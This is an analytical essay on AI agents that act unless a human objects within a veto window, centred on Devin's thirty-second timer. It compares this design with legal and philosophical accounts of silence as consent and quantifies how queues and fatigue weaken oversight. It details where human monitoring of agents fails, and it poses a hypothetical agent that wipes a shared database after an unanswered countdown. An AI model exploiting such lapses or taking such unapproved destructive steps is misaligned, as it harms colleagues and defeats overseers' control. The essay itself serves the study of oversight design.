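# Silence as consent: oversight in which an AI agent proceeds unless a human objects

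## What notify-and-proceed oversight is

In notify-and-proceed oversight, an automated system announces what it is about to do and then does it unless a person objects in time. Cognition's coding agent Devin works this way. When a user describes a programming job, Devin searches the code, picks out the relevant files and shows a plan. According to *Interactive Planning*, Cognition's guide to this feature, Devin by default waits thirty seconds for a reply and then starts work. A user who wants longer can click "Wait for my approval" or change the default in the settings.

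Cognition introduced the planning step with Devin 2.0, reasoning that working out what a programming task involves can take as long as doing it. The company calls reviewing the plan "always helpful" and recommends the button for complex tasks, but review is optional by default. If Devin proceeds with a bad plan, the result is usually just wasted effort, because the user can still inspect and edit the code afterwards. Allowing only thirty seconds to object would be riskier before a bank transfer or a database deletion, which may be hard to undo.

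*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system that pursues goals by acting, where a chatbot would only answer or ask permission at each step. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a more practical test to choose 30 products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. An agent had to use software tools at least three times on its own, choose those tools itself, be able to change things on a computer, and handle loosely worded instructions.

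The overseer is the person who receives the notice and has the power to object. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. It notes that with AI agents this job tends to fall to the user, who is also trying to get something else done. Devin's overseer, for example, is typically a programmer who handed over the task to stop thinking about it.

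### Four designs

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. The paper treats autonomy as a choice separate from the agent's capability, so the same model can be used in any of four designs.

In an ask-and-wait design, the agent does nothing until a human explicitly approves. The coding agent in xAI's *Plan Mode* stops at the same point as Devin, after showing a finished plan, but it edits nothing until the user accepts. An ask-and-wait design can also have a time limit. Temporal, which makes software for running long processes reliably, publishes an example agent that pauses before a risky action and cancels it if the approver refuses or the time runs out.

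Under notify-and-proceed, the action instead goes ahead when that timeout expires. The pattern is used for agents' questions as well as for Devin's plans. Gamecraft's *Auto approve* describes an optional setting that shows a countdown on the first suggested answer to an agent's question and selects that answer when the countdown ends, after sixty seconds by default. Timers like this became a matter of dispute in 2026.

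An act-then-report agent tells the human about an action only after finishing it. *Human intervention and review*, a help article by Sam B. for the automation software Magical, recommends this for work such as scheduling and reordering supplies, where speed matters and mistakes are recoverable. The article offers a test: "If we catch a mistake within 24 hours, is that fast enough?"

Some agents send no notice. Among the 30 products they studied, Staufer and colleagues found six business products whose agents can start on a trigger, such as an incoming email, and run with no human involvement during the task. There may be a log, but nobody gets a message to check it.

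The designs differ most when the overseer is not sitting attentively at the screen.

| Design | Overseer asleep | Overseer busy | Overseer unconvinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-and-wait | Nothing happens until the overseer wakes | The job waits, or the overseer approves it unread | The overseer withholds approval and the agent stays put |
| Notify-and-proceed | Time runs out and the agent acts | The agent acts unless the overseer breaks off other work in time | The agent acts unless the overseer turns the doubt into an objection in time |
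| Act-then-report | The agent acts and a report waits | The agent acts and the report joins the others | The overseer can undo only what is reversible |
| Acting without notice | The agent acts | The agent acts | The overseer must first discover the action, from a log or from its effects |

The difference between the two agents is clearest when a programmer is unsure about a plan and wants to open one more file before deciding. xAI's agent waits for the decision, while Devin goes ahead unless the programmer presses the button. Pressing it takes little effort, provided the programmer is at the screen and knows what the button is for.

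An objection can prevent an action only if it stops the agent in time. The veto window is the time between the notice and the action. Veto latency is the time from sending the notice until an objection stops the agent, including the time a human takes to notice the message, read it and decide, and the time the machine takes to halt. If the latency is longer than the window, a notify-and-proceed design works like act-then-report. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an agent that asks only after committing to an irreversible step as having given "notification rather than control".

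Real products mix the designs. In the survey by Staufer and colleagues, three command-line tools for programmers asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, while four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Two browser agents offered no easy way to intervene once a task had begun. Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and four had none despite running on their own. These counts are based on public documentation at the end of 2025. The researchers did not test the products, so some may have undocumented stop buttons.

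### The scale of automation

Engineers had a place for the veto window long before there were AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They ranked ten ways of dividing the work between operator and computer, from the human doing everything to the computer deciding and acting alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale and separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This separation is useful for describing Devin, which searches and analyses the code without a veto window and gives the user thirty seconds to object only before it carries out its plan.

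The designs that matter here are in the middle of the scale. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) prints a version in which the machine at level 5 "executes that suggestion if the supervisor approves", which is ask-and-wait. At level 6 it "allows the supervisor a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At level 7 it "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the supervisor", which is act-then-report. From level 8 upwards, the machine tells the human about an action only if asked, only if its own rules require a report, or never.

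Silence stops the action at level 5 of the ten-point scale but lets it proceed at level 6. Dekker and Woods object that the scale lists what a supervisor may do but leaves out the hard part, which is how to decide whether and when to intervene. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration, reproduces the ten levels and advises that where uncertainty and risk are greater, a system should go no further than suggesting a preferred action, which is well below level 6.

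Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish management by consent, in which automation needs approval, from management by exception, in which it acts unless someone overrules it. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, mainly because pilots wanted control. Their preference shifted towards exception under high time pressure, under high workload and for less critical tasks. Low criticality is a sensible reason to let a machine go ahead. Time pressure and workload are more problematic reasons, because they make the help welcome but also leave the pilot less able to monitor what the machine does. The survey measured what pilots prefer, which may not be the safest choice.

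Management by exception began in offices and factories. Dekker and Woods trace it back more than a century and quote the management theorist Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 wanted managers to receive only condensed reports that an assistant had already checked for unusual results, good and bad. In the mid-1970s, engineers applied the idea to machines and gave the assistant's job to a computer. Taylor's manager could safely ignore whatever the assistant had not marked, but Devin's user receives the whole plan with nothing marked and has to find any mistake before the countdown ends.

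### Why designers let agents proceed

The most obvious reason to let an agent proceed by default is that waiting for approval can stall its work. Someone might give an agent a long job in the evening and find in the morning that it stopped after two minutes to ask about a file name. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of the design guidance from Amazon's cloud business, lists approval steps without a timeout as a common mistake because agents then "stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable".

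As agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, people can no longer approve each one, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A person who runs several agents at once reaches that point sooner. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that oversight can cost so much that it undermines the commercial reason for using an agent.

According to FAA guidance, a badly timed interruption can also delay a person's response to a malfunction elsewhere. Frequent requests can lead to alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts as they become frequent and mostly unimportant. Mitchell and colleagues describe a version of this among users of AI agents, who keep approving prompts but stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) likewise warns that review quality can fall when requests come too often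 or under time pressure. This argument supports making fewer requests more than it supports using a countdown, which spares the user from having to answer but hurries anyone who wants to read the plan.

All these reasons justify a time limit better than they justify acting when the limit expires. Temporal's example agent can wait for hours or days without using any computing power, and its timeout cancels the action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that the software track which planned actions depend on one another, hold back only the one that needs approval, and continue with the rest. AWS recommends timeouts that pass the request to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. The one advantage of proceeding by default over these approaches is that the held action gets done while nobody is there, which is useful when the action is easy to undo.

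AWS's official advice is based on the same consideration. It sorts an agent's actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk actions that it can reverse without asking anyone. For medium-risk actions, which make up the middle tier, AWS requires only "operator awareness". If an action carries a high risk or cannot be undone, a person has to approve it first. AWS wants developers to enforce the tiers in a gateway that checks each action before it runs, so that the sorting does not depend on the agent's judgement.

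The middle tier is the loosest because "operator awareness" could describe either a message that leaves time to object (level 6) or a message about something already over (level 7), and AWS does not specify which. A company could therefore follow the advice and give its staff no veto. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* is stricter about how an agent leaves the approval tier, recommending that developers relax approval requirements once an agent's record shows it is reliable. Devin's thirty seconds, by contrast, apply from the start unless the user changes the setting.

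### Permission and checking

When the thirty seconds pass and Devin starts, someone looking back might conclude that the user allowed the plan, and also that the user read it and found nothing wrong. But a user can give permission without reviewing the plan, or review it without giving permission. A programmer who knows about the countdown, starts a job and goes to lunch has arguably given permission, but hasn't checked the plan. If another programmer reads the plan closely, spots a wrong file and objects five seconds too late, Devin has started without permission even though the programmer checked the plan properly.

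People who are watching can also stay silent because they are unsure, not because they agree. Dekker and Woods recount a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants at the Dutch firm Hoogovens. Supervisors there noticed problems but frequently let them escalate, because they could see little of what the control system was doing and did not know how their own intervention would interact with its automatic corrections.

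Whether a human gave permission affects who is responsible for the result. Philosophers and lawyers accept silence as consent only under certain conditions, including that the silent person knew of the question and could easily have refused. Even when those conditions aren't met, a veto window can shift blame to the person who didn't object. *AI Agents Under EU Law* discusses the legal scholar Fink's warning that, under the human oversight the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, the overseer may become a "liability sponge" who absorbs responsibility for failures that no one in that position could realistically prevent. A record that a notice was sent and no objection received would make it easy to shift responsibility to the overseer in this way.

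Checking affects whether anyone catches a mistake, and it has two parts. The attended share is the fraction of notices that the overseer starts to review before the veto window closes. The detection rate is the fraction of reviewed harmful actions that the overseer recognises and stops. The detection rate can be low even when the attended share is high, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system, or to miss what it fails to flag, instead of checking independently. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* asks evaluators to measure detection, mental load, recovery, and the quality and timing of interventions, rather than only confirm that an approval button exists.

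A log of expired countdowns contains none of those measurements, but developers could easily mistake it for a record of approval. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar mistake with ordinary approvals. If developers count a tired user's quick click as evidence of success, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next careless approval more likely. An expired countdown is weaker evidence than a click, because the user may not have been present.

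## When silence counts as consent in philosophy, law and diplomacy

A countdown that expires without an objection is poor evidence that anyone read the plan, but it could still count as permission. Philosophers, judges and diplomats have had to decide when silence counts as agreement.

### Simmons's five conditions

In *Tacit consent and political obligation* (1976), the philosopher A. John Simmons proposed conditions under which silence counts as consent. He restated them in his book *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). In his example, the chairman of a company board closes a meeting by announcing that the next one will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday, and that attendance is mandatory. He asks for objections, and nobody speaks. According to Simmons, the members have consented, which gives the chairman a right to move the meeting and the members a duty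 to attend.

Simmons calls this consent tacit because people give it by remaining silent and inactive, but he thinks it binds them just as much as shouting "aye" would. He separates the act of consenting, which is what matters, from the feeling of approval. A member who hates early meetings still consents to the change by keeping quiet, while a member who would have welcomed it has not consented if nobody asked.

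Silence is a sign of consent, on this account, only under five conditions:

1. It is perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and the silent person is aware of this, which includes being awake and knowing what is happening.
2. There is a definite period of reasonable length for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person can tell when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and reasonably easy to use.
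5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person who objects.

Conditions 1 to 3 rule out silence caused by breakdowns in communication, where people misunderstood the situation, did not know the procedure or thought they had more time. Condition 4 rules out silence from inability, as on a board where members could dissent only by doing a perfect back handspring. Condition 5 rules out silence from fear, as when the chairman is also the local magistrate and imprisons anyone who objects. If members were only nervous about speaking to him, or worried about losing a lift to the station, that would not invalidate their consent. Simmons concedes that condition 5 is open to dispute, because one could instead call a frightened person's silence genuine consent that does not bind, though it creates no obligation on either view.

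Simmons developed the conditions to test a claim by the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Locke held that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there or merely travels on its highways tacitly consents to its government. Simmons objects that people would then be giving binding consent without intending to, which he calls "a patent absurdity". Most residents have never been asked to agree when they could have refused. If they owe the state obedience in return for its roads and police, he argues, the reason must be something like fairness or gratitude rather than consent.

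A state could ask its residents to choose formally between staying, which would count as consent, and leaving. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates describes Athens as letting any adult citizen who dislikes its laws leave with his property, and treating those who stay as having agreed. A formal choice like this could satisfy conditions 1 to 3. Simmons doubts that it could satisfy 4 and 5, because emigrating is difficult and people often cannot take what they value most, such as home, family and friends. He quotes David Hume, who compares staying in one's country to staying on a ship after being carried aboard asleep, when the only way off is to leap into the ocean.

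Some philosophers want a looser test. In *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, Cíbik (2022) defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent and argues that it can then be a key part of a theory of political legitimacy. A person who let an AI agent's countdown expire without objecting would easily meet that definition. But the absence of dissent means more when a country's residents have had years to protest than when a person has had half a minute to object.

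### Contracts and personal data

The leading English case on silence in contracts concerns a message much like the one a notify-and-proceed agent sends. In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), Paul Felthouse wanted to buy a horse from his nephew John, but they had misunderstood each other about the price. Paul wrote offering to split the difference, and added that if he heard nothing more he would consider the horse his. John did not reply, though he told William Bindley, who was auctioning John's farm stock, to keep the horse out of the sale. Bindley sold it by mistake, and Paul sued him. Paul lost because the court held that the horse had never become his, since he had no right to impose a sale that John could escape only by writing to refuse.

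The ruling is strict, since the nephew evidently wanted his uncle to have the horse. He approved of the sale but never told his uncle, which illustrates Simmons's distinction between an attitude and an act. The case establishes only that nobody can give another person a duty to reply just by announcing that no answer means yes, so it leaves open that silence can sometimes be acceptance. In *The Law of Contracts*, the American legal scholar Samuel Williston writes that a person may be silent for a variety of reasons, and that the silence remains ambiguous even if the offer stated that it would count as assent.

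American law recognises some exceptions. Section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law, describes three situations in which silence can be acceptance, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exceptions* (2016) lists:

- Someone takes the benefit of services that they could have refused, with reason to know that the provider expected payment.
- The offer allows acceptance by silence, and the silent person intends to accept.
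- Because of earlier dealings, it is reasonable to expect the person to speak up only if they do not want to accept.

The exception for intended silence is hard to apply to an agent, because a timer runs out in the same way whether or not the user intended anything. The exception for earlier dealings is more promising. If a user has let twenty plans go ahead, a developer could argue that the user's silence now means yes. That would be a fair inference if the user had been reading the plans, but otherwise the expired timers show only that the user is usually away.

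Courts are also more willing to treat silence as acceptance when the silent party invited the proposal and had plenty of time to respond. In *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway*, a US case, a customer ordered meal through a company's salesman and later asked for delivery, believing that the contract was in force. The company had never told him it was rejecting the order, although its salesman could have done so every week and it could have written or wired on any day. The court treated the company's silence as acceptance. An English appeal court similarly inferred that a customer had accepted an insurance policy because she did not reject it for seven months. Like the meal company, Devin's user invited the proposal, by asking for the work, but has far less time to reject the plan. An agent's plan is not a contract offer, so none of these cases settles what an expired timer means in law.

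EU data protection law is stricter. Recital 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an explanatory passage reproduced in Deceptive Design's *GDPR Recital 32*, rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes as consent to the processing of personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, applied the same principle to Planet49, a German company that ran promotional lotteries online. People who signed up had to untick a box to refuse cookies that would track them for advertising. In *Storing cookies requires internet users’ active consent* (2019), the court announced that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent. It added that consent must be specific, so pressing the button to enter the lottery did not count as agreeing to the cookies.

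*Cookie consent clarity* (2019), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court ruled this way because the judges thought it "impossible" to determine objectively whether someone who left the tick in place had consented. That person might have ignored the message entirely. The same is true of someone who lets a countdown expire. The rule binds an agent's developer only where the developer relies on the user's consent to process personal data, which most steps in a coding plan do not involve.

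### Institutions that rely on silence

Some organisations nevertheless make serious decisions by silence. NATO takes all its decisions by consensus after its members consult one another (NATO, 2023). According to the Atlantic Council (2024), an American think tank, the Secretary General or a committee chair may circulate a proposal with a deadline when the alliance needs a written decision and national representatives cannot give their governments' positions at the meeting. If no member objects in writing by the deadline, NATO considers the proposal approved. If a member does object, which diplomats call breaking silence, the proposal normally goes back to the committee for more work.

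Governments sometimes stay silent for reasons other than agreement. The US Congressional Research Service (2003) describes how the procedure lets a government that dislikes a measure avoid confronting its allies in person and avoid press reports that it is out of step. Greece, for example, chose not to object when it knew its allies wanted military action against Serbia. Its silence was permission in Simmons's sense, a deliberate act by a government that understood what would follow, but it did not show that Greece thought the action was wise.

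The Council of the European Union, where national governments meet, also has a silence procedure. Its 2006 rules allowed the procedure only for listed purposes, such as appointing members of advisory committees and answering written questions from members of the European Parliament. In both cases, the governments' ambassadors had to examine the draft first, so silence counted as consent only after people had read and discussed the text.

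The EU's regulation of AI relies partly on silence as consent. The AI Act lets the European Commission adopt delegated acts, which fill in or adjust details of the law. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a delegated act takes effect if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months of being notified. Either institution can extend the period by another three months. They can also end the wait early if both tell the Commission they will not object, which leaves a different record from letting the deadline pass.

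Drug regulation in the United States offers a closer parallel to an AI agent, because the action that follows the silence can injure someone. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect thirty days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency gives the go-ahead sooner or imposes a "clinical hold". If the agency does nothing, the trial may lawfully begin, even if no official has looked at the application.

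Two safeguards limit the risk of letting a trial start on the FDA's silence. Under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2025), the FDA must tell the company in writing when it received the application, so both sides know when the waiting period began. An ethics committee must also review and approve the trial, according to Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities*. That approval has to be explicit, so a trial never goes ahead on the regulator's silence alone.

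Objections also take effect quickly. When the FDA was drafting the rules, one commenter wanted most holds to begin only after the company had exhausted its appeals. The agency replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that it had tailored the procedure to a process that gives reviewers little time to decide whether a study should begin or continue. A hold can therefore stop a trial already under way, so a reviewer who misses the thirty-day deadline can still prevent further harm.

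The FDA's silence is not enough for one kind of trial, in which researchers study emergency treatments on patients who cannot give informed consent. Under the rules in CustomsMobile's *Title 21* (2025), such a trial may not proceed without the FDA's prior written authorisation.

In both diplomacy and drug regulation, the notice goes to an organisation with staff whose job is to read it, so colleagues can cover for a diplomat who is on holiday. The overseer of an AI agent often has no deputy to read notices when they are away.

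### Devin's timer against the conditions

Devin's thirty-second timer does best on conditions 4 and 5, which governments have the most trouble meeting when residents must emigrate to register dissent. The timer satisfies condition 4 because objecting takes one press of a button, and condition 5 because a user who objects loses only time.

Condition 1, awareness, depends on whether the user is watching. Simmons assumes that all his board members are awake and have heard the chairman. A programmer watching the screen when the plan appears is in the same position. One who started the job and left may know that a plan will appear, but not that it has appeared or what it contains. Unless they agreed beforehand to let plans proceed, their silence is not consent to this one.

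Thirty seconds is a definite period, as condition 2 requires, but whether it is reasonable depends on the plan. According to Cognition, Devin's plans often include snippets of code and links to the relevant files. Following those links to verify the agent's findings can easily take longer than thirty seconds. However, the user only has to realise in that time that they want longer, and press the button. Thirty seconds is enough for that if the user is paying attention and the plan looks complicated. It is less likely to be enough when a plan looks simple but contains a mistake, because nothing prompts the user to ask for more time.

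Condition 3 requires the user to know when the chance to object ends. Someone who has read Cognition's guide knows the default, and regular users presumably learn it from experience. A newcomer used to software that waits for an answer could easily assume that Devin will wait too. Their silence would then result from a mistake about the deadline, which is one of the misunderstandings Simmons wants to exclude.

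An attentive user who knows how the timer works can therefore give real consent by letting it expire. However, Simmons requires all five conditions, and an expired timer does not show whether the first three were met. The judges identified this problem in the Planet49 case.

### Permission given in advance

A defender of the timer could answer that the user had already agreed to treat silence as consent by choosing the setting. Simmons leaves room for this answer, since he writes that his conditions need not hold if the person somehow confirms that their silence is meant as consent.

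Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, imagines a board member who is daydreaming when the chairman proposes a new meeting date and asks for objections. Simmons would have to deny that this person consented, because the silence was not intentional. Edward thinks colleagues could quite normally tell the daydreamer afterwards that anyone who did not object consented and now has to attend. He suggests that people could be protected from unwanted obligations if silence counted as consent only when they were responsible for it. The daydreamer was responsible, having been capable of listening.

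That argument does not apply well to AI agents. A board member is supposed to pay attention at a meeting, but a programmer who gives a job to an agent to free up time for other work has not neglected anything by looking away.

Edward's second argument applies better to agents. Suppose that people who join a board must first agree that, whenever the chairman makes a clear proposal and invites objections, silence will count as consent, whatever the silent member intended. People can change their rights by consenting, and Edward sees no reason why they could not do so in this way. A programmer who opens Devin's settings, understands the timer and decides to keep it has made a similar arrangement. If they then go to lunch, they are using the timer as they meant to, and it would be odd for them to complain that Devin started without permission.

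This defence works only if the user made a choice. Recital 32 of the GDPR accepts "choosing technical settings" as a way to consent but rejects pre-ticked boxes. Thirty seconds is Devin's default, and people often keep defaults without thinking about them. A user who has never opened the settings is closer to Planet49's customers than to Edward's board members.

Even a deliberate choice to let silence count as consent has limits. Suppose a programmer has kept the timer on and asks an agent to fix a failing software test. The ninth step of the agent's plan is to wipe and rebuild a database that other teams also use. Nobody expected a small repair to involve this, and the timer runs out while the programmer is away.

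The advance permission plausibly covers the ordinary parts of the job, such as reading files, editing code and rerunning the test, but it is much more doubtful that it covers wiping the database. Edward distinguishes his board agreement from a contract with small print. Someone who signs a contract without reading it still consents to the small print, because the contract contains those terms. The board agreement specifies only how the chairman can obtain consent, not what he will propose. A timer setting is like the board agreement, since it sets a number of seconds and doesn't mention databases. The permission therefore depends on the agent having proposed the wipe clearly, and a brief mention in the ninth step of a long plan may not be clear enough. If the agent decides to wipe the database only after the countdown has ended, the human had no proposal to object to.

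Whether consent is binding can also depend on the stakes. Edward accepts that consent sometimes creates no obligation, as when someone agrees to do something radically evil or a child agrees to hard labour. He also leaves open the possibility that unintentional consent could create minor obligations but not an obligation to obey a government. By the same reasoning, an agent might be entitled to rename some files under a plan that nobody read, but not to destroy a month of other people's work.

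The colleagues who rely on the shared database are a further obstacle to finding consent, because they received no notice and had no chance to object. In a passage of the 1976 article that Edward quotes, Simmons defines consent as giving someone else a special right to act where the consenter "is normally free to act". If the programmer was not free to wipe the database, no setting the programmer chose could give an agent the right to do so.

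The defender might finally say that the programmer would have agreed if asked. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forms and conditions* accepts this kind of argument for treating an unconscious injured person who would have consented if able to. But unlike a doctor in an emergency, a coding agent can usually wait until the person is able to answer. If the programmer is at lunch, waiting delays the work by an hour or so.

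Advance permission is therefore a good answer to the complaint that an agent started a routine job without asking, but people often give it so that they don't have to look at what the agent does.

### What AI law and guidance require

The AI Act approaches oversight from the checking side, and its main provision on the subject, Article 14, does not mention consent. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight has to be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to the task must be able to:

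- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance, so it does not prohibit notify-and-proceed. A veto window could be one way for people to intervene, but a developer would find it hard to show that people can "effectively" oversee a system whose notices they may not see in time. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Silence is not enough for these systems, because the organisation using one may not act on an identification until at least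 two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities can be exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also argues that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. A warning about over-reliance would also not give Devin's user more time to read.

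None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. Under the amending regulation, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include sorting job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Ordinary coding is not a listed use, so an agent like Devin would usually fall outside Article 14.

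Researchers and developers have meanwhile described a stricter practice. A companion report in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, on managing the risks of agents, compares how several major platforms arrange human oversight (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. LangChain's software for building agents lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. The report concludes that these designs share the principle that, before a consequential action, an agent must be able to pause, give a human structured information, and resume only on "an explicit, recorded decision".

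An expired timer fails that standard because there is no decision to record. A setting chosen in advance may be explicit and recorded, but it does little better because the user chose it before seeing any information about the action. However, the standard covers only consequential actions, and carrying out a plan to edit code may not be one if the user can later discard the edits. Bengio and colleagues also cite warnings from Anthropic and Perplexity that too many approval requests cause fatigue.

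Much therefore depends on which actions count as consequential. The companion report cites Singapore government guidance that lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour, and limits set by the user. Wiping the shared database would probably meet the first three. The outlier trigger is the most useful for actions nobody foresaw, since users would not have set limits against them. It is also the hardest to implement, because the software has to detect that a step is unusual for the job before it can ask for approval.

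## The arithmetic of a veto window

A small model can show when explicit approval is worth the delay it causes.

Suppose that a fraction p of an agent's actions are harmful. Call the attended share (notices reviewed in time) a, and the detection rate (harmful actions caught on review) d. A notify-and-proceed design then stops a·d of the harmful actions. An ask-and-wait design stops d of them, because every action waits for the overseer, but the waiting costs an average of D per action. If each harmful action does damage worth H, waiting is worthwhile when

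p·d·(1−a)·H > D

The left side is the damage multiplied by the chance that the action is harmful, the overseer would have caught it, and its notice would have expired unread.

Suppose p is 1%, the overseer gets to half the notices in time, and the damage is $10,000. Waiting is then worth up to $6.80 per action if d is 13.6%, a rate from an experiment on how well people catch an automated system's errors, and up to $45 if d is 90%. The expected damage per action, which would be $100 without oversight, is as follows:

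| Design | d = 13.6% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Notify-and-proceed | $93.20 | $55 |
| Ask-and-wait | $86.40 | $10 |
| Difference | $6.80 | $45 |

If an unanswered request delays a job overnight and costs the company $30, the company should wait for the good checker but not for the poor one. Proceeding is still unsafe with the poor checker, because most of the damage occurs under either design. The company would do better to improve the checking or keep the agent away from such actions.

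The model assumes that the overseer checks equally well under both designs, which may be false. It also sets a to the average share of all notices that the overseer reads, but the outcome depends on the share of harmful notices they read. If an agent does its riskiest work at night, an overseer who reads half of all notices may read almost none of the harmful ones.

### What silence reveals

An expired timer is evidence of safety only to the extent that the overseer would have objected to a harmful action. If the overseer never objects to harmless actions, the chance of harm given silence is

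p(1−ad) / (1−pad)

The numerator is the chance that an action is harmful and nobody stops it. The denominator is the chance that the overseer stays silent for any reason. With p at 1% and an overseer who reads every notice in time, silence lowers the chance that the action is harmful to 0.87% if d is 13.6%, and to 0.10% if d is 90%. If the overseer reads only half the notices, those chances are 0.93% and 0.55%, respectively. If nobody is watching, the chance stays at 1%.

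Real overseers sometimes object to harmless actions, which makes their silence less informative. If an overseer objected to harmless and harmful actions at the same rate, their silence would be no evidence of whether an action was harmful, however carefully they read.

A log of expired timers can therefore be badly misleading. If 100 of 10,000 notices announce harmful actions, an overseer who reads half of the notices and detects 13.6% of the harmful actions in them stops about seven, and the other 93 go ahead. A developer who counted objections would think the agent about fifteen times safer than it is, putting its error rate at 0.07% instead of 1%. This record would not justify relaxing approval requirements in the way the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends.

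### How a queue lowers the attended share

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an estimate of how the attended share falls as notices arrive faster. Suppose that notices arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per minute, and that the overseer can review μ per minute. If a review takes 20 seconds on average, μ is 3. The ratio ρ = λ/μ is the fraction of the overseer's time that reviewing takes up. With a veto window of W minutes, the share of notices that expire before their review starts is

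ρe^(−(μ−λ)W)

where e is a constant, about 2.718. The first factor, ρ, is the chance that the overseer is busy when a notice arrives. The second is the chance that the wait then outlasts the window. The attended share a is whatever remains. For a 30-second window, W is 0.5.

| Notices per minute | Share of time spent reviewing | Average wait for a review | Expired before review starts | Expired before review ends |
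|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 10 seconds | 12% | 37% |
| 2 | 67% | 40 seconds | 40% | 61% |
| 2.7 | 90% | 3 minutes | 77% | 86% |

At one notice a minute, the overseer is free two-thirds of the time but still reaches one notice in eight too late. At 2.7 a minute, the overseer still has some spare time but reaches three-quarters of the notices too late, because notices arrive unevenly and the backlog from a busy spell lasts beyond the next few windows. At three or more a minute, the backlog grows without limit.

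The last column applies to products whose timer keeps running while the overseer reads. Devin's user can stop the timer by pressing the button to wait, so they only need to start reading before it runs out.

The calculation assumes that the overseer has no other work, which is optimistic. Twenty seconds is an illustration, not a measured response time. The formula also assumes a particular spread of review times, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If several agents finished planning at the same moment, they would produce larger bursts than random arrivals do.

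These results assume that the overseer reads every notice in turn, including those whose window has already closed, which makes the results look worse than they need to be. An overseer who skipped expired notices would miss about 9%, 18% and 26% at the three rates, so an interface that removes expired notices from the list could help a great deal. The overseer would then have to catch the skipped actions some other way or leave them unexamined.

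Switching to ask-and-wait prevents notices from expiring but does not shorten the queue. At 2.7 requests a minute, the average action would wait more than three minutes for an answer, which would raise D. The delay would at least be visible, whereas under notify-and-proceed the backlog clears as timers expire, so a manager who looks at the queue may see nothing wrong.

### How fatigue lowers the detection rate

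Load can also reduce how well people review the notices they do get to. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a human reviewer who tires. A software guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets low-scoring actions run, and sends the rest to the reviewer for approval. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to C reviews, the reviewer catches every dangerous action, so d is 100%. Each further review lowers d by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20% after another 40 reviews.

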